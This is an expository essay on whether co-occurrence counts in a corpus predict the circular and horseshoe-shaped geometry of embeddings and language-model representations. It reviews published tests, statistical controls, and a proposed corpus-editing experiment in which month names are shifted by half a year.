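Evidence is weakest when researchers calculate the embeddings from the same counts they used for the prediction. If those counts have the symmetry, the shape follows mathematically. Storan and colleagues acknowledge this for their chord embeddings, calling the result "theoretically guaranteed". Such a test can still reveal something about the text, because real counts might have lacked the symmetry. Using separate texts for the prediction and the embeddings, as they did with some of Bach's chorales, also prevents the same chance fluctuations from affecting both.

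Comparing the calculated vectors with separately trained embeddings tests whether training produces those vectors. A language model is a harder test because the theorems don't cover it, but only if every parameter of the prediction comes from the corpus.

If researchers make their forecast before anyone examines the vectors, they can't fit the theory to a known result. The best evidence comes from changing the training text, retraining the model and checking whether the geometry changes as predicted. Without that test, counts and vectors could agree because both reflect something else, such as the tokeniser.

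| Kind of evidence, weakest first | Main published tests |
|---|---|
| Embeddings calculated from the same counts | Months, dates and years (Karkada and colleagues); months, chords and star guides (Storan and colleagues) |
| Separately trained embeddings | Number spikes in GloVe and FastText (Fu and colleagues); the circle of fifths in popular songs (Lahnala and colleagues) |
| Language model, with parameters set from a corpus | Months and years in Gemma 2 2B (Karkada and colleagues); trees in Gemma 2B (Nava and Wyart); number spikes in pretrained models (Fu and colleagues) |
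| Forecast made before looking | None from corpus counts; in part, the higher harmonics of the sky sphere (Storan and colleagues) |
| Geometry after a change in the training text | Number spikes and residue classes (Fu and colleagues) |

The deletion of month pairs also belongs in the first row because it involved no retraining. The table omits the neural-network tests for US states and chords because their predictions didn't use corpus counts.

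The sky sphere result comes closest to a forecast. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported only a sphere. The theorem implied further components in a definite order, and five of the seven models have them in that order. But the vectors were already public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the forecast came before the analysis.

In all their changes to ordinary text, Fu and colleagues kept each number as common as before. Their experiments therefore show that these frequencies are enough to produce the spikes, but not that the spikes move when the frequencies change. Making multiples of 7 much more common should add a spike at period 7, but nobody appears to have tried it. The geometry of residue classes, however, did change with the text.

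### Horseshoes in votes and genes

Arches and waves also appear in data that have nothing to do with language. Archaeologists saw arches when they tried to order finds by age, and ecologists saw them in counts of species at different distances from a lake. Psychologists call the pattern the Guttman effect.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explained the pattern using votes in the US House of Representatives. They took 401 members who had voted on at least 90% of the roll calls in 2005. The distance d between two members was roughly the share of the 669 votes on which they disagreed. The team converted each distance to 1 − exp(−d), which compresses large distances, and applied multidimensional scaling, a relative of principal component analysis that starts from distances. Each party formed its own horseshoe, with its members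 roughly in order of ideology.

For members evenly spaced along a line, they proved that the coordinates are approximately sines and cosines with variances proportional to 1/(1 + a²). The frequencies a satisfy

- a · cot(a/2) = −1 for the sines
- tan(a/2) = a/(2 + 3a²) for the cosines

Substituting a = 2k turns these into the formulas of Karkada and colleagues for an open sequence with s = 2, so the same curve describes legislators and years. The factor of 2 arises because one line has length 1 and the other length 2. The first two frequencies are 3.67 and 6.39, which makes the first component 2.9 times as strong as the second.

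An exponential kernel isn't necessary either. Diaconis and colleagues note that much of their analysis still holds if they use the distances directly, so that similarity falls linearly with distance. They also mention that the arch arises more generally because, in tables of this type, one component rises along almost the whole sequence while the next rises once and then falls. Plotting one against the other always gives a horseshoe.

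Geneticists met the same problem. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues mapped the principal components of European genetic data and interpreted the gradients across the continent as traces of ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, showed that similar gradients can arise without any such migration if people tend to be genetically similar to those who live nearby. According to the review *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, later simulations found that when a population does expand, the gradient often runs at right angles to the direction of expansion, and in those cases anyone who read the direction of migration from the map would get it wrong.

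This objection applies to the maps of US states as well as to the sky sphere. Anything that made Gemma 2 2B's vectors for neighbouring states similar would produce slow waves across the country.

Karkada and colleagues could accept all of this. They claim that co-occurrence fades smoothly with distance and that models inherit this property. The horseshoe theorem would then explain why such different models develop the same shapes. This is a fair reply, but it means the arch is not evidence of where the similarity came from. Only features that other smooth kernels would not produce can provide that evidence.

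### Predictions that could still fail

One such feature is whether the ends of a sequence meet. A smooth kernel on an open line cannot put December next to January. The corpus counts predict a closed loop for months and an open curve for years, and either prediction could have been wrong.

The relative strength of the components is more specific. The table compares three kernels for the twelve months, taking the variance of the one-cycle ring as 1. The width of the bell-shaped (Gaussian) kernel is chosen so that its two-cycle ring matches that of the exponential kernel:

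| Kernel | Two cycles a year | Three cycles | Four cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, s = 1 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Bell-shaped | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Straight line, reaching zero at six months | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

The straight-line kernel produces no two-cycle ring, so the third component would rise and fall three times a year instead of twice. The saddle in Gemma 2 2B is therefore evidence against this kernel, even though a straight-line decline gives a good arch for an open sequence. The bell-shaped kernel does produce a saddle, and only the three-cycle ring clearly distinguishes it from the exponential kernel. The text8 eigenvalues given earlier cover only one and two cycles, so they cannot distinguish these two kernels.

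For the years, an exponential kernel makes the first component 1.7 times as strong as the second when s = 0.5, 2.3 times when s = 1 and 2.9 times when s = 2. A kernel that declines in a straight line makes it 4 times as strong. Since the counts determine s, a measured ratio in a language model could contradict the prediction, but the published comparison with Gemma 2 2B consists of plots. A fair test would use the kernel of |M*| instead of that of M*, because the negative eigenvalues can change the ratios.

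Irregularities such as the kinks at the two world wars may be the most distinctive evidence. If a language model's curve of years had kinks of the right size at the same dates, a general tendency towards smoothness could not explain them. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) combines principal component analysis with kriging, a method for modelling spatial data, to correct for the genetic similarity of nearby populations. Researchers could likewise subtract the best-fitting smooth kernel from a model's Gram matrix and test whether the counts predict the remainder.

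### Free choices and their controls

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. If each layer had an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there would be a 74% chance of at least one passing. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure is lower, but the same problem affects every choice researchers make after seeing the results.

| Choice | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Set of words | Months, chords and stars, chosen for their symmetry | Test every group that meets a rule written in advance |
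| Corpus | Four of 24 astronomy books | Repeat the selection with shuffled positions, then test on new text |
| Window | 16 words for months, 3 chords for Bach, 30 words for stars | Report results for a range of windows |
| Layer | Layer 3 of ChordBERT, chosen for its strong symmetry | Fix the layer in advance, or choose the best layer for each shuffle too |
| Prompt | Only prompts about nearness in the night sky | Fix the prompts in advance and include neutral ones |
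| Omissions | "May"; the strongest component for states in Gemma 2 2B | Report results with and without them |
| Kernel | The values 10 and 20 for the states | Fit the kernel to counts and compare it with rivals |

Most of these choices are sensible, but readers can't tell how much they matter together unless the researchers also report results for the alternatives.

Permutation nulls are the most common control. They show whether the order of the words matters, provided that each shuffle goes through the same selection as the real data. They do not address the horseshoe objection, because shuffling destroys the smoothness along with the order. Any similarity that fades with distance will beat a shuffled version of itself. To test the kernel, researchers need alternatives that keep the words in order, such as the bell-shaped and straight-line kernels above. The tests on Bach's chorales are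 a good model, since Storan and colleagues compared their symmetry with seven alternatives on held-out chorales.

Held-out text protects against fitting noise but not against a bias that runs through the whole corpus. If an encyclopedia seldom uses star names to refer to stars, the held-out half will have the same bias.

A frequency-matched baseline tests whether a shape comes from how common the words are rather than from which words they occur with. Fu and colleagues built one by redrawing every number at random from the overall frequencies. Redrawing month names the same way would make all twelve equally associated with every other word. The theory based on M* predicts that the ring would then disappear, so any ring that survived would need another explanation.

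### Whether the model has to use the shape

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six places round a ring of months. The ring method was a natural guess for a language model that has such a ring, because small networks trained on modular addition represent numbers as points on circles and use the circles to add.

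To find where this happens, the researchers searched each layer for a small subspace that carries a single quantity, such as the starting month. They tested each subspace by copying its contents from one prompt into another. Copying eight dimensions at the final token just before the layer 18 MLP changed the starting month, and therefore the answer, as intended in more than 95% of cases. Just after this MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and a subspace for the answer had appeared.

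Within the MLP, ordinary sums depend mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Switching them off reduced accuracy on these sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%. The neurons that met the same threshold for months, weekdays and hours are all among these 28, except for one hours neuron. The 28 neurons respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and none has a period of 7 or 12. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a plain-language account by the company behind the study, links this sharing of neurons across tasks to the limited number of parameters available during training.

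The best evidence against calculation on the ring is that the model represents 9 and 21 differently in layer 18, although both lead to September. A ring with only twelve positions can't separate them. The model also answers some month questions wrongly after adding correctly. For questions like "twenty months after October", copying the state into an ordinary addition problem produced the right sum (30 in this example) in 63% of attempts.

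The failure to find a ring at the final token in layer 18 is weaker evidence, because the circular probe used only the five strongest principal components and could have missed a faint ring. The team also studied only one model and only forward steps, not questions such as how many months lie between July and September. They did not investigate how the model converts 14 to February, and the ring could have a role in that step.

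We therefore can't infer from a ring that a model calculates by rotation. The prediction of a ring from corpus counts is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on the model using the ring. If Llama-3.1-8B does not add on the ring, this also weakens the rival explanation that models arrange months in a ring because it makes adding them easier.

Other models do use curved representations. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the number helix matters for addition and subtraction. Modell fitted a curve of release dates in Llama 2-7B, then changed the model's representations by adding vectors that trace the curve. This shifted the model's answers about when songs, films and books came out towards the years he had chosen. A claim that a shape explains a model's behaviour requires a test of whether the model uses that shape. For testing predictions from corpus counts, examining the right token matters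 more. In Llama-3.1-8B, that token is the month name in the question.

### An experiment that could refute the theory

A decisive experiment would change the counts so that the theory predicts a different shape, not just a weaker ring. For example, an experimenter could go through a training corpus and independently replace each month name, with probability p, with the month half a year away, so that some mentions of January become July and vice versa.

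A half-year shift inverts a one-cycle wave but leaves a two-cycle wave unchanged. If a fraction p of mentions are shifted, averaging them with the rest multiplies the one-cycle wave's height by (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, and its variance by (1 − 2p)². At p = 50%, the one-cycle wave would vanish, and January and July would be interchangeable.

As a control, a second set of models would learn from text in which the same share of month names had become another month at random. This does as much damage to the text but weakens all the waves equally, so their ratio should stay the same. If the one-cycle ring starts out 3.5 times as strong as the two-cycle ring, as in the earlier example with s = 1, the approximate forecasts are:

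| Share of month names changed | One-cycle ÷ two-cycle variance, half-year shifts | Same ratio, random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 0.56 | 3.5 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 3.5 |

With half-year shifts, the two waves should be equally strong at about 23%, or at about 17% with the weaker starting ratio of 2.3 found in text8. Above that percentage, the strongest plane should place January next to July. The actual forecast should come from M* for each edited corpus, since the simple rule assumes moderate associations and equally common months.

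Researchers would publish the forecast before training. They could then train models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, as Fu and colleagues did, using three random seeds for each of the nine conditions. The tokeniser should give each month a single token. Using the same tokens for the corpus counts would reduce confusion between the month "May" and the verb, which is usually lowercase.

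Measuring the ratio would mean applying the Fourier transform to the input embeddings of the twelve months in calendar order. This requires no choice of layer, prompt, principal component or rotation. Random noise adds about the same power at every frequency, so it would pull the ratio towards 1 but should not push it below 1.

The models could well depart from the forecast, because a transformer can use the rest of a passage to recognise that a month is out of place, and might learn the true calendar from the unchanged mentions. Agreement would show that a calculation from pair counts can predict how a language model's geometry responds to its data. It would not prove that pair counts alone determine the shape, because the shifts also change patterns over longer stretches of text. If random replacement also pushed the ratio below 1, the reversal would not be specific to the half-year shifts,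 and the result would not support the theory.

The theory would fail for language models if, at 40% half-year shifts, embeddings calculated from the edited counts had a ratio well below 1 while all three trained models still had a ratio well above 1 and represented the months on a single ring in calendar order.
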